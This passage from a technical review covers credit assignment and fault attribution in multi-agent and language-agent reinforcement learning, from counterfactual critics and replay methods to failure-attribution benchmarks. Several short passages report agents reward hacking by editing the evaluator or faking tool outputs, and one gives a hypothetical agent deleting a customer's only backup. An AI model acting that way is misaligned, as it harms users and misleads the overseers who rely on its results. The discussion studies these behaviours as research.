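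In the machine example, this can reverse the sign of the credit. Suppose the controller chooses between slow and fast starts with equal probability, but the data for some situation contain only slow starts, for which the critic correctly predicts a return of −0.1. If the critic also correctly predicts −0.3 for a fast start, the slow start's credit is −0.1 − (−0.2) = +0.1. If it wrongly predicts 0 for a fast start, the slow start's credit is −0.1 − (−0.05) = −0.05, so the safer action is blamed even though the critic fits the data perfectly in both cases.

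The proof assumes that the critic can change one prediction without affecting any others. A neural network cannot do this freely because its predictions share weights. The shared weights may provide a reasonable guess about untaken actions, but the guess is hard to check in a large team. For example, eight agents with 20 actions each have 25.6 billion possible joint actions at every moment. This difficulty may matter especially for harm, because a policy that has learned to avoid a dangerous action produces little new data about it.

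Moghaddasi tested whether supplying the missing outcomes would fix the problem. At 128 randomly chosen agent steps in each round of training, 4 of the 19 untaken actions were replayed for one step each, and the critic was trained on the results as well. The burn score fell from 27.3% to 26.9%, but the shared reward still did better in all eight pairs. In a trial with three seeds, adding a separate output for each type of agent made the agents' rankings much less alike, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.30, but the burn score was again 26.9%. Critics trained on replays of more than one step remain untested.

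### Why 256 replays did not settle the order

The replays were too noisy to show whether the critics ranked actions correctly. With 16 replays, the measured credit was about as large as its sampling error. Moghaddasi compared the credit from one half of the replays with the credit from the other half. The agreement for the four critics was 0.002, 0.147, −0.449 and 0.104, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The critics' rankings had almost no correlation with the rankings from replay, but a perfect critic could have scored just as badly because the replays were so noisy.

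Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of replays, so going from 16 to 256 only cuts it to a quarter. Moghaddasi ran 256 replays of each action for one critic. The measured credit was 2.0 times its sampling error, but the 95% interval for this ratio ran from 1.1 to 3.0. Its lower end was below the 1.4 required by the standard set in advance, where the real differences between actions are as large as the noise. Grading this one critic on eight moments had already taken about 330,000 continuations of the fire.

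Shared random numbers help less over a whole episode than over one step. After the first changed action, the agents in each version of the fire respond to what they observe there, so the versions can diverge. Replay therefore gave precise credit for the immediate effect of a treatment but a very noisy ranking of actions by their final effect.

### When a written record can be replayed

Teams of language models are easier to rewind than fires, because their messages are text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, give the condition for an exact replay: the record must contain everything that affects what happens next. They distinguish three kinds of system:

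- Recorded: the record includes every relevant message, tool result, memory and routing decision, and the replay restores all of them.
- Resampled: some random component is missing from the record, but the replay can draw it again with the correct probabilities. This adds noise but no bias.
- Hidden state: something relevant is neither in the record nor open to a correct new draw. The replay may then be wrong by any amount.

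C3 restores the record to the point just before a message, draws several alternative messages from the same model, and lets the rest of the team finish several times after each one. The credit of a message is its average reward minus the average reward of the other alternatives. This credit is exact in the sense that it is unbiased, but it still contains sampling error because the later messages are new random draws.

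Chen and colleagues tested the ranking on mathematics problems that two models solved together, one writing a plan and the other writing the solution. For each of 100 plans held back for testing, they ranked four alternative plans by 16 fresh continuations of each and used this ranking as the reference. C3's ranking from four continuations correlated with the reference at 0.69, compared with 0.29 for a learned critic. Two separate references correlated with each other at 0.73, so C3 came close to the highest score that such a noisy reference allows.

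C3 and the reference use the same procedure, so their agreement mainly shows that four continuations were enough for this team. The critic's low score is more informative, although the critic was trained on only 400 decision points. Retraining it on two and four times as many continuations did not close the gap. The critic still has the advantage of needing no new continuations to evaluate a message.

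Four continuations per opening message were too few to rank the messages reliably in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split each message's continuations in half and compared the rankings from the two halves. The average correlation was 0.64 for the team of two, 0.15 for a chain of five agents and 0.01 for a chain of ten. The first agent in the chain of ten only restates the problem, so its alternative messages differed very little in value. The variance of their true values was 0.003, compared with 0.077 in the team of two, and the noise was about twice that of the team of two. According to the formula Chen and colleagues use to explain these results, the chain of ten would need roughly a hundred continuations in each half, instead of two, to match the team of two's reliability.

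With n alternatives and c continuations of each, the noise in C3's credit has variance σ²n/(c(n − 1)), where σ² is the variance of the reward after a given message. This variance does not depend directly on the number of agents, and the measured noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times the prediction in chains of all lengths. Longer chains are harder to judge because one message often matters less to the outcome and a fixed budget has to cover more messages.

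With messages limited to 512 tokens, training with C3 raised the team's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark to 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same score. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the differences were much smaller. C3 reached 89.5%, compared with 88.9% for a method with a learned critic and 88.5% before any training, though C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic method.

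### Deleting an agent is a different comparison

A test that takes less computation is to delete an agent's message and see how well the rest of the team does without it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* uses this test in its method, CCPO. A Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the reward for the joint answer minus the reward when the Solver answers alone.

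Chen and colleagues argue that this credit is biased. Deleting the message changes what the Solver reads, and the result measures the value of having a Thinker at all, not whether this message was better than others the Thinker might have written. More runs do not reduce this error, but it is the same for every alternative message at that point, so their ranking stays correct.

Across 150 points measured in a team of three agents, the error was close to zero on average but often large in single cases. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. At the 52 points where the message mattered most, half of the errors lay between −0.08 and +0.19. Where the later agents depended on the message but the sampled alternatives were equally good, 22 of 23 errors were exactly zero.

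The CCPO paper, by contrast, proves that its credit does not bias the policy gradient. Both results are correct because they concern different quantities. The Solver's result without the Thinker does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting it works like subtracting any other baseline. The error that Chen and colleagues describe appears when someone compares credit between agents or between moments, such as when deciding which agent contributed most to a failure. Deletion is then a reference action, like doing nothing, and the size of the blame depends on that reference.

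Noise is a more immediate problem for training. Suppose the Solver is right half the time, with or without the Thinker. Because CCPO samples its two runs independently, a quarter of the Thinker's messages would get +1 and another quarter −1, although none of them made any difference. The variance of this credit is 0.5, twice that of the shared reward.

In CCPO's tests, removing the Thinker from the trained teams lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so the two runs must often differ by luck alone. Compared with a shared reward, CCPO's credit improved MATH500 accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points for four models trained with GRPO. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On the AMC23 competition problems, one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 45%, while another's rose from 25% to 35%. With a different training algorithm, one model's MATH500 score fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. Each figure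 comes from a single training run, and CCPO needed extra computation, so these results are weak evidence for the method.

### The same luck for a language model

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) applies common random numbers to language models that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search tool and the grading are deterministic, so the only randomness comes from how the model samples its words. Its method, TWICE, uses the Gumbel technique described earlier to turn random numbers into word choices.

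TWICE labels each random number by its turn, line and position in the line. To judge a search query, it draws a different query and reuses the original random numbers in all later turns. The labels keep the two runs aligned even if the new query is longer. The query's credit is the original run's score minus the score of the second run, which Surio and colleagues call the twin.

This credit is provably correct on average, no matter how closely the two runs stay aligned, because each run on its own is an ordinary sample from the model. Using the same random draws in both runs, instead of separate ones, multiplies the variance of the credit by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. In the paper's experiment, ρ averaged 0.57, which reduced the variance to 43% of its value with separate draws.

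Shared luck helps most when a decision has a small effect on an outcome that is otherwise uncertain. The table shows the results of the earlier two-standard-error test for pairs of actions with different harm rates. It assumes ideal sharing, in which the safer action never causes a harm that the other action would have avoided.

| Harm rates of the two actions | Pairs of runs needed with new luck | Pairs needed with the same luck |
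|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 30 | 16 |
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 20,000 | 400 |
| 0.003 and 0.001 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

The saving is fiftyfold in the second row but only twofold in the third. When harm is rare, two runs with separate luck seldom both end in harm, so there is little shared bad luck to remove.

Surio and colleagues estimated the true advantage of 1,036 decisions, using 128 runs for each. They counted how often each method gave credit the wrong sign, excluding decisions whose estimated advantage was within 0.05 of zero. GRPO, which gives the whole run one score, was wrong for 31.8% of the remaining decisions. A method that runs one alternative with separate randomness was wrong for 21.7%, and TWICE was wrong for 6.9%.

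Most of this improvement seems to come from ties. Among the pairs used in training, 71% of twins ended with the same score as the original run and so gave zero credit, 7% gave credit with the wrong sign, and 22% gave credit with the right sign. With separate luck, 48% of pairs tied, 22% had the wrong sign, and 30% had the right one. Using a single twin therefore replaces much of the wrong blame with no blame, but it also gives the right sign less often. In a small artificial task where exact answers were available, Surio and colleagues broke ties at random. The two approaches were then about equally accurate with one pair (56% for twins and 57% for separate luck), but twins were more accurate with 16 pairs (89% and 76%).

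The reference signs are also uncertain. When success is about as likely as failure, an average over 128 runs has a standard error of about 0.04, nearly as large as the smallest advantages counted, so some of the apparent mistakes could be errors in the reference.

Even with a perfect twin, the answer for a single run depends on how the random numbers are labelled. Labelling them by their position in the whole run, instead of by turn and line, is equally correct on average, but it pairs the same original run with a different twin, and ρ drops to 0.29. Both schemes estimate how good the decision was on average, so neither is proof that the decision caused that particular failure.

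Better credit led to better training. Across seven sets of questions, a three-billion-parameter model answered 42.7% correctly after training with TWICE, compared with 40.3% for the method with separate luck and 37.4% for GRPO. TWICE generated 1.7 times as many tokens per update as GRPO.

### What a replay cannot restore

Hidden state can make replay miss the most serious harms. If an agent deletes a customer's only backup and engineers later restore the text of the run but not the file, the backup is still missing when the alternative action runs. The customer loses the data either way, so the deletion gets no blame. Chen and colleagues therefore treat any system as having hidden state unless someone can show that its record is complete or that a replay can correctly redraw what is missing. Surio and colleagues note that live web searches and tools that change stored data need caching before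 a replay can reproduce their results.

Nobody can rerun a real collision to see whether braking earlier would have helped, so an engineer has to replay it in a simulator. The result is only as accurate as the simulator, and every replay will omit any hidden cause that the simulator's equations leave out. Replay in these studies also changes only one action at a time, so it can miss overdetermined harms like that of the two leaking tanks.

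Of these four projects, only FLARE has a harm as its outcome, and that harm is a simulated fire. Its training signal rewards agents for preventing burning but never assigns them blame for causing it. C3, CCPO and TWICE mostly measure whether a model answered a question correctly. These experiments did not test whether a critic that misjudges plans for a mathematics problem also misjudges dangerous actions, though it may well do so. Engineers can also use replay to look for the step that made a run fail, which is closer to looking for the cause of a particular harm.

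## Can the faulty step in a language agent's failed run be found?

A language agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as searching the web, running code or writing to another agent. When a run fails, engineers want to know which step to fix. A training algorithm would ideally penalise only that step, but common ones do not search for it. In published tests, the best methods identify the faulty agent in about 65% to 80% of failed runs, but the faulty step in only about 30% to 50%.

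### One score for every token

As described earlier, GRPO gives every token in a run the same credit, and so does its successor DAPO. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, write the credit for answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers to the same question. Suppose six of eight answers are right and earn 1, while the other two earn 0. Every token in a right answer gets +0.58, and every token in a wrong one gets −1.73, even if the mistake is in only one sentence.

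Some of the noise from blaming sound sentences cancels out. A sentence that appears in all eight answers gets zero total credit, because its positive and negative credits cancel (6 × 0.58 ≈ 2 × 1.73). But runs with dozens of turns soon diverge, so a good step may occur in only one of the eight. If that run fails, no other run in the group offsets the penalty, and the algorithm needs many more runs to correct it.

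### What counts as the faulty step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the step that most later work tries to find. A mistake is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the fault:

t\* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0

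Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, τ is the original run, and τₜ is the run with step t corrected. This is the but-for test with a correct action as the reference action, so it also has trouble with joint causes. Suppose an agent has to add two prices, and misreads the first at step 3 and the second at step 7. Correcting either step alone leaves the total wrong, so neither is decisive. Zhang, Yin and colleagues avoid this result by also correcting every action after step t, which puts all the blame on step 3.

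The definition also ignores later chances to recover. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent makes up a fact and a verifier, whose job is to catch such errors, misses it two steps later. Correcting the made-up fact would have saved the run, so the agent is at fault under the first definition. The paper instead assigns fault to the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, which is the verifier's.

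Taken literally, their definition would often pick the last step, because a language model could catch an earlier mistake at any time before it submits its answer. The people who label the runs therefore have to judge whose job it was to catch the error. The two definitions can pick different steps in the same run, so a method that scores well under one may score badly under the other.

Even under a single definition of the faulty step, it can be unclear which step is at fault. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, describe a run that failed because the result broke a requirement about a five-minute walk. The faulty step could be step 14, where the orchestrator (the agent that directs the others) gave its instructions, or step 16, where the browsing agent overlooked the requirement. The failure became visible only at step 19.

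### The first benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 systems of language agents. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, each for a particular task, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step at fault in each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

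The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the faults. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole record at once. It named the right step most often, in 14.2% of cases, when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. These figures are averages over the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task. Random guessing, averaged the same way, finds the right agent in 20.6% of cases and the right step in 11.6%, so the best method for finding steps was barely better than chance. For runs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on steps fell to nearly zero.

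Despite these errors, all three reading methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents was most often at fault when the researchers added up the results. That could help an engineer decide which agent to improve, but it would not help a training algorithm that penalises steps in individual runs.

### Labels from replay and planted faults

Hand labelling is too slow to produce much training data. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates it with two procedures. The first starts from a failed run. A language model that knows the correct answer proposes a small correction to the first step, without revealing the whole solution, and the system continues from there. If the run still fails, the procedure restores the original step and tries the next one. It labels the first step whose correction leads to success as the faulty one.

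The second procedure starts from a successful run, corrupts a randomly chosen step and lets the system continue. If the run then fails, the corrupted step is labelled as the fault. The two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six systems. The researchers used these runs to train a model with eight billion parameters to find faults.

Replays can succeed by chance, which can lead to the wrong step being labelled as the fault, one earlier than the real one. If a system has a 30% chance of succeeding whenever it restarts from an early step, even when the correction does not help, then with one replay per step there is an 83% chance that at least one of the first five steps appears decisive. Repeated replays, or the shared random numbers of TWICE, would reduce this error. Corrections that hint at the answer would also bias the labels towards early steps, because the search begins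 there. If no single correction saves the run, as with the two misread prices, the run gets no label, so the training data from failed runs leave out some joint causes.

In one of the paper's cases, a system had to find the region where a company sold the most infant formula. The browsing agent downloaded a file with the wrong date at step 2, the code failed at step 6, and evidence of the wrong date appeared at step 11. The trained model correctly attributed the run's failure to step 2, while an untrained model of the same size attributed it to the code.

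### Reading the record as a graph

CHIEF, the method of Wang, Wu and colleagues, needs no replay or special training. A language model divides the record into subtasks and notes what each agent observed, thought, did and produced. It links each step to the earlier steps whose output it used, then writes a standard that each subtask should have met. The method searches backwards for subtasks that did not meet their standard, then looks within them for the agent and step at fault. It discards errors that a later step corrected.

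The last stage of CHIEF, called "counterfactual attribution", uses a language model to judge from the record of the run what a correction would have changed, without rerunning the task with that correction.

The table compares results on Who&When. The first three rows give the higher score where the researchers tested both with and without the correct answer.

| Method | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems |
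|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Best GPT-4o method for each measure | 55.2% | 8.8% | 54.3% | 25.5% |
| AgenTracer | 69.1% | 20.7% | 69.6% | 42.9% |
| CHIEF | 77.6% | 29.3% | 76.8% | 52.0% |

The faulty step is easier to find in the generated systems partly because their runs have at most ten steps. The percentages for the hand-built system are based on 58 runs, so CHIEF's lead of almost nine points over AgenTracer in finding the step amounts to five runs. CHIEF also used worked solutions to tasks in GAIA and AssistantBench, the two sources of Who&When's questions. If those solutions closely resembled the tested tasks, CHIEF would score lower on unfamiliar ones.

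### The gain from full records

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures in the dataset impossible to attribute reliably. For example, if an agent doesn't follow a requirement, the record may not show whether the agent received it.

Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. It includes every prompt, message and tool result from those runs, and software that can rerun them. The table's three rows show how the same type of agent performed with different amounts of information, which always included the correct answer to the task.

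| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Full records improved accuracy at identifying the faulty step by about three quarters, while replay added only three percentage points. Replay tests only steps that look suspicious in the record, so it can easily miss a faulty step that doesn't. Without the correct answer, accuracy fell to 26.1% with the full record and 27.6% with replay.

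Early faults were the hardest to find in Magentic-One's runs. The full-record method found 8% of the faulty steps in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may do no visible damage until much later, and both this method and ordinary credit assignment tend to miss faults whose effects are delayed.

People also disagree about which step was faulty. In the first round of labelling, annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.72 on the faulty agent and 0.64 on the faulty step. Discussion settled the uncertain cases, but a method that matched the final labels perfectly would still reproduce some debatable judgements.

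The newest model in TraceElephant's comparison is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so these figures don't show the limit of what current models can do. *ReCast* (2026) tests a method on 175 of the benchmark's failed runs, which average 25.1 candidate steps each.

### Masking part of the reasoning

Another approach removes part of a model's reasoning and measures how much less likely the final answer becomes. Khandoga and colleagues replace a span of text, such as one calculation, with padding tokens, which normally only fill unused space. The importance of span s is

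I(s) = log P(a | x, r) − log P(a | x, r without s)

Here x is the question, r is the reasoning and a is the model's answer. The method multiplies the credit of each token in a span by a weight from 0.5 for the least important span to 4 for the most important. It needs one extra pass through the model for each span, but no replay.

The weights change the size of the credit but not its sign, so every correct step in a failed run still gets blame. The method also measures how much each span supported the answer, not whether it contains an error, so some of the spans it picks out in a wrong answer may be correct.

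One of the paper's examples shows how this could go wrong. A guest at a buffet with 36 dishes wants to avoid mango, and the model correctly works out how many dishes remain. The step calculating that a sixth of 36 is 6 has the highest importance score, 806, and the final subtraction has the lowest, 102. If the model had made a mistake in the subtraction and the scores had stayed about the same, the correct fraction step would have received about eight times as much blame per token as the mistake.

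The subtraction may score low because the next sentence repeats its result, so masking either one alone leaves the answer unchanged. This is another case of overdetermination, in which masking one span at a time gives little importance to a mistake that the model states twice.

Khandoga and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems with three models of up to three billion parameters. Accuracy was 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points higher than with DAPO, though the final gain was statistically significant for only one model. Reversing the weights lowered accuracy for all three, which suggests that the scores contain useful information. On programming tasks, the method gave no consistent benefit. Khandoga and colleagues suggest this is because a program depends on many parts being right at once, and their search for spans looked mainly for arithmetic.

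For 3.5% of spans, masking the span made the model's answer more likely. These "distractors" made up a slightly smaller share of the spans in wrong answers than in right ones, since wrong answers contained 76% of the distractors but 83% of all spans. The paper links distractors to failure because of the 76% figure.

The main objection to masking is that it produces text unlike any the model was trained on. Khandoga and colleagues concede that their models' pretraining did not include padding in the middle of a text. The answer's probability may therefore drop because the input is strange, not because information is missing. C3 and TWICE avoid this problem by sampling a different step from the model itself, but this requires generating new continuations.

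### Checking that the altered run is plausible

In *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Meng (2026) tries to screen out implausible alterations. The method selects up to eight steps in a run and alters each in four ways: deleting it, paraphrasing it, substituting other evidence, or changing a tool's output. A frozen copy of the model then finishes the task four times for each kind of alteration. The step's credit is the estimated chance of success with the original step minus the chance with the altered one.

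Before these continuations, a validity check rejects alterations with broken syntax or invalid tool calls. It also rejects those that score too low on support from the evidence or logical consistency with the context. The check reduced the share of altered runs that were unlike anything the model normally produces from between 12.8% and 17.1%, depending on the type of task, to between 5.1% and 7.2%. Removing the check lowered average task success from 78.9% to 77.4%.

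Meng warns that invalid alterations, hidden state in the environment and faulty automatic checks can still bias the credit. The credit also measures how useful a step is to the frozen model, which may differ from the model in training. Meng stresses that the alterations measure different effects. A perfect paraphrase, for instance, would leave a false claim in place and so give it no blame. But the training signal still combines the four effects into a weighted sum.

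The combined method did better than any single alteration, whose success rates ranged from 74.7% to 75.6%. A comparison method that learned from the same altered runs without Meng's estimator reached 75.4%. The combined method also reduced reward hacking, meaning shortcuts such as editing the evaluator or faking a tool's output. Human auditors found such shortcuts in 4.6% of its runs and 8.1% of the comparison method's runs.

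### If the labels became penalties

Suppose a training algorithm put the whole penalty for a failed run on the step that a fault-finding method identified. If the method were right 30% of the time, the faulty step would receive 30% of the penalty on average, compared with 4% if the penalty were spread evenly over a 25-step run. But in the other 70% of failed runs, a step that was not at fault would receive the entire penalty, 25 times its share under an even split.

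These mistakes cancel out on average if the method is equally likely to wrongly blame a step whatever the agent did there, because the false penalties then work like a baseline and leave the expected gradient unchanged. They cause bias if the method wrongly blames one kind of action more often than another. For example, a failure becomes visible at a tester's step only if the tester reports the fault. If the method mistakes the visible failure for its cause, it penalizes reporting, and more training runs only strengthen that penalty.

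The results for Magentic-One suggest that such a bias is likely. If 100 failures all began in the first third of a run, a method that finds 8% of such faults would penalise the wrong step in 92 of them, so bad planning would go largely unpunished. Penalising agents instead of steps would help, but at an accuracy of about 66%, about a third of the penalties would still go to the wrong agent.

None of these benchmarks tested what happens when a model is trained on a method's judgments about which step was at fault. AgenTracer's explanations improved existing systems by 4.8% to 14.2%, but the systems received them as written advice for the next attempt and could ignore bad suggestions. Meng's experiments come closer because they added errors to the automatic checks that supply the training signal. With 20% noise, task success fell from 78.9% to 73.2%, and measured reward hacking rose from 3.9%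 to 8.9%. Fault-finding methods make errors more often than that, and their errors may be less random.

The failures in these benchmarks are wrong answers and unsolved programming tasks, not harms. An agent can also do damage while completing its task, and a search that starts from failed runs would miss that case.

Some tasks allow credit to be assigned without guessing which step was at fault. *VICT* (2026) splits the final check on a task into parts, such as whether an agent booked a flight, kept to the budget and chose the right route. It then gives credit only to steps that the record connects to one of those parts. This requires a program that can check the result, and no step would be blamed for a harm that the program does not check for.

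## What do agents learn to avoid when blame is misplaced?

A single misplaced penalty makes an action slightly less likely. If the agent keeps trying the action, later outcomes tend to correct the error. The error can last if the agent stops, because it no longer sees those outcomes.

### When misplaced blame averages out

Crediting every action before a reward sometimes reinforces bad actions. In his essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski argues that these errors are noise that pulls in different directions, so they should eventually cancel and leave the correct gradient.

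Blame for an unavoidable penalty also cancels out on average. Suppose every episode ends with a penalty of −1, and an agent without a baseline takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. Each penalty makes the action just taken less likely. A is blamed nine times as often as B, but in units of the step size, each update after A lowers A's log-odds by 0.1, while each update after B raises A's log-odds by 0.9. The average change in A's log-odds is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

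This argument requires unbiased credit. An outdated hindsight model or a confounded log can produce errors in the same direction every time, and repetition reinforces them. Demski adds that the agent must meet the same situations repeatedly, which may take far too long outside a simulator. The agent must also keep trying every action, because it gets feedback only on the actions it chooses.

Agents trained with ordinary policy gradients keep trying other actions, at least in simple problems. *Small steps no more* (2025) considers repeated single decisions among a fixed set of actions with different average rewards. It proves that the policy converges to the best action with probability 1 for any constant step size. As one action's probability approaches 1, the updates in its favour shrink, so the policy never settles on it fast enough to stop trying the others.

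That guarantee holds only in the limit, which can take a long time to approach. If an action is worth 0.2 more than its only alternative, the expected gradient for its log-odds is 0.2p(1 − p), where p is its probability. If early bad luck pushes p down to 1%, following the average gradient back to 50% with a step size of 0.1 takes about 5,400 episodes, and starting from 0.1% it takes about 51,000.

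Faster algorithms can lose the guarantee. The natural policy gradient rescales each update, so updates no longer shrink as the policy becomes more certain. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested this method on a choice between two actions, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0, with a baseline of −1. The credit was unbiased, but 5, 14 or 22 of 100 runs got stuck on the worse action, depending on the step size.

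Those runs failed because of misplaced praise. With a baseline of −1, even the worse action gets credit of +1, so whatever the agent does becomes more likely. With a high baseline, most actions get blamed and the agent keeps switching, so it learns more slowly but is less likely to get stuck. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the policy's value as the baseline can ensure convergence to the best policy. Blame spread over all actions therefore causes little lasting avoidance. The risk is greater when one action is blamed and the agent has an alternative that never is.

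### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after this kind of learning. A learner that repeats what went well and avoids what went badly will correct its overestimates, because it keeps trying the actions it overrates. But it stops trying the actions it underrates, so those errors persist and bias it against risky and unfamiliar options.

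Suppose an action yields +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, so it averages +0.2, while doing nothing yields 0. The learner adds up the action's results and abandons it for good once the total falls below 0.

Let r be the probability that the total ever falls one point below its current level. It falls at once with probability 0.4. Otherwise it rises by one and must then fall twice, so

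r = 0.4 + 0.6r²

The solutions are 1 and 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The smaller solution applies because the total tends to rise and may never fall. Two thirds of learners therefore eventually give up an action that is good on average, and about half of all learners give it up by the third trial.

If the probabilities are reversed, so that the action is worth −0.2, the opposite mistake is to keep taking it, and every learner eventually stops. Learners that wait until the total falls to a lower level make the first mistake less often but lose more from the second, as the table shows.

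| Total at which the learner gives up | Learners who abandon the good action | Average trials of the bad action before giving up | Average number of −1 results in those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 67% | 5 | 3 |
| −3 | 30% | 15 | 9 |
| −5 | 13% | 25 | 15 |
| −10 | 2% | 50 | 30 |

Denrell and March describe the same trade-off in general terms. Slower or less precise learning protects good options from early rejection, but it also makes learners persist longer with bad ones. If each −1 is an accident, this persistence leads to more accidents.

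Most learning algorithms take a disfavored action less often rather than abandoning it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that this is enough to bias a learner's estimates. In the paper's example, a learner samples an option whose results have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two samples average above zero, the learner takes ten more, and otherwise only one more. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

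The bias arises because later samples dilute good first impressions more than bad ones. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after ten more samples, whereas a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3 after one more. The bias fades as samples accumulate, but Denrell proves that it has the same direction for any distribution of results, as long as better first impressions lead to more samples.

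In this example the bias is also proportional to the standard deviation of the credit. With a standard deviation of 5, the expected final average is −0.705. The noise would cancel under a fixed sampling plan, but it causes a bias when the learner uses the noisy credit to decide what to try next.

Correct statistical reasoning does not remove the effect entirely. In Denrell's analysis, Bayesian learners, who give less weight to small samples, make estimates that are right on average across learners, but most learners still underestimate. In two simulated cases, 53.4% and 57.7% ended with a negative estimate, although only half of the options were bad. The bias reverses if learners investigate bad first impressions more than good ones. A safety team that retests only the actions that looked dangerous would therefore tend to miss dangerous actions that looked safe by chance.

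### Evidence from people

People's trust in strangers shows how selective feedback can preserve an error. In *Trust as a personal resource*, Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues describe a game in which one person can keep $10 or send it to a stranger. If sent, the money quadruples, and the stranger either splits it evenly or keeps it all. About 75% of people split it, but participants typically underestimate this share by 20% to 30%.

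In one experiment, participants watched 56 videos of such strangers and decided whether to trust each one. Some learned what the stranger had done only if they chose to trust, some learned after every decision, and some never learned. The undue mistrust disappeared only in the group that got feedback after every decision, though the original report, *Why So Cynical?*, describes it more cautiously as reduced. Participants were already too mistrustful before the videos, so the experiment shows that selective feedback fails to correct an error, not that it created one.

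In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) studied a case closer to misplaced blame. In their experiment, 101 people decided whether to collect honey from beehives. The bees varied in four features and were dangerous only if they had a particular combination of two. A harvest from friendly bees earned 2 cents, and a sting cost 10 cents. One group saw results only for the hives they harvested, while the other also learned what they would have earned or lost at the hives they avoided.

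In a later test without feedback, the first group chose correctly on 71.5% of trials and the second on 81.5%. People in the first group more often acted as if a single feature made bees dangerous, so they avoided many friendly hives. They also estimated that 35.8% of hives were dangerous, while the second group estimated 28.2%, a difference that was only marginally significant. The true figure was 25%. The groups' average earnings did not differ significantly, partly because a few people with full feedback harvested almost everything.

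Simulated learners fell into the same trap, but not when they received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen hives. The trap therefore came from which results were missing, not how many. Rich and Gureckis note that a simpler effect, in which one unlucky result makes people avoid a single option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

### Whether counterfactual credit breaks the trap

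Counterfactual credit can keep agents from rejecting an action early by removing noise. Suppose the +1 and −1 in the worked case came from luck that affects every action equally, and the action earns 0.2 more than its alternative would have. Comparing the two under the same luck then gives a credit of +0.2 every time, so agents don't abandon the action.

But this works only if the same luck affects the alternative. If the alternative is doing nothing and always yields 0, the credit is still +1 or −1, and two thirds of learners still give up. Many harms fit this case, because an agent that stays still avoids the accidents that come with acting.

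Showing the learner what the abandoned action would have yielded in each episode would solve the problem. The learner's running total would keep changing after it gave up and, because the action is good on average, would eventually rise above zero and stay there. Any learner that can resume the action would then return to it for good. A simulator can provide this information by replaying episodes, and a few real tasks also reveal it.

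A model trained on the learner's own records may not help. A learner that gives up after n trials has a total of −1, so its recorded average is −1/n. A model fitted to those records predicts a loss however many alternative episodes it simulates, so none of the learners returns to the action. The model might do better if it could use evidence from similar actions, but the agent couldn't check that guess while it avoided the action. The same problem affected the critics in the wildfire experiments when they evaluated actions that nobody took.

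Continuing to try the action is a more dependable remedy. If a learner whose total is −1 still takes the action in 1% of episodes, the total first returns to zero after an average of five trials, or about 500 episodes. Chung and colleagues prove that sampling every action often enough, and correcting the credit for the altered sampling, restores convergence for the natural policy gradient with any bounded baseline. However, the agent also keeps trying actions that are dangerous. For the bad action in the worked case, a 1% trial rate would cause six accidents per thousand episodes.

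Accurate feedback about untaken actions can also mislead if it covers only immediate results. Otto and Love (2010, *You don't want to know what you're missing*) found that telling people what they would have earned from other choices severely impaired their ability to maximise long-term gains. The information drew their attention to options that paid more immediately but less over time. Replaying a single step with a different action could mislead an agent in the same way if the harm comes later.

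### Agents that learn to stay still

No experiment described below follows misplaced credit all the way to lasting avoidance. Some measure cautious behaviour, and others measure credit for individual steps.

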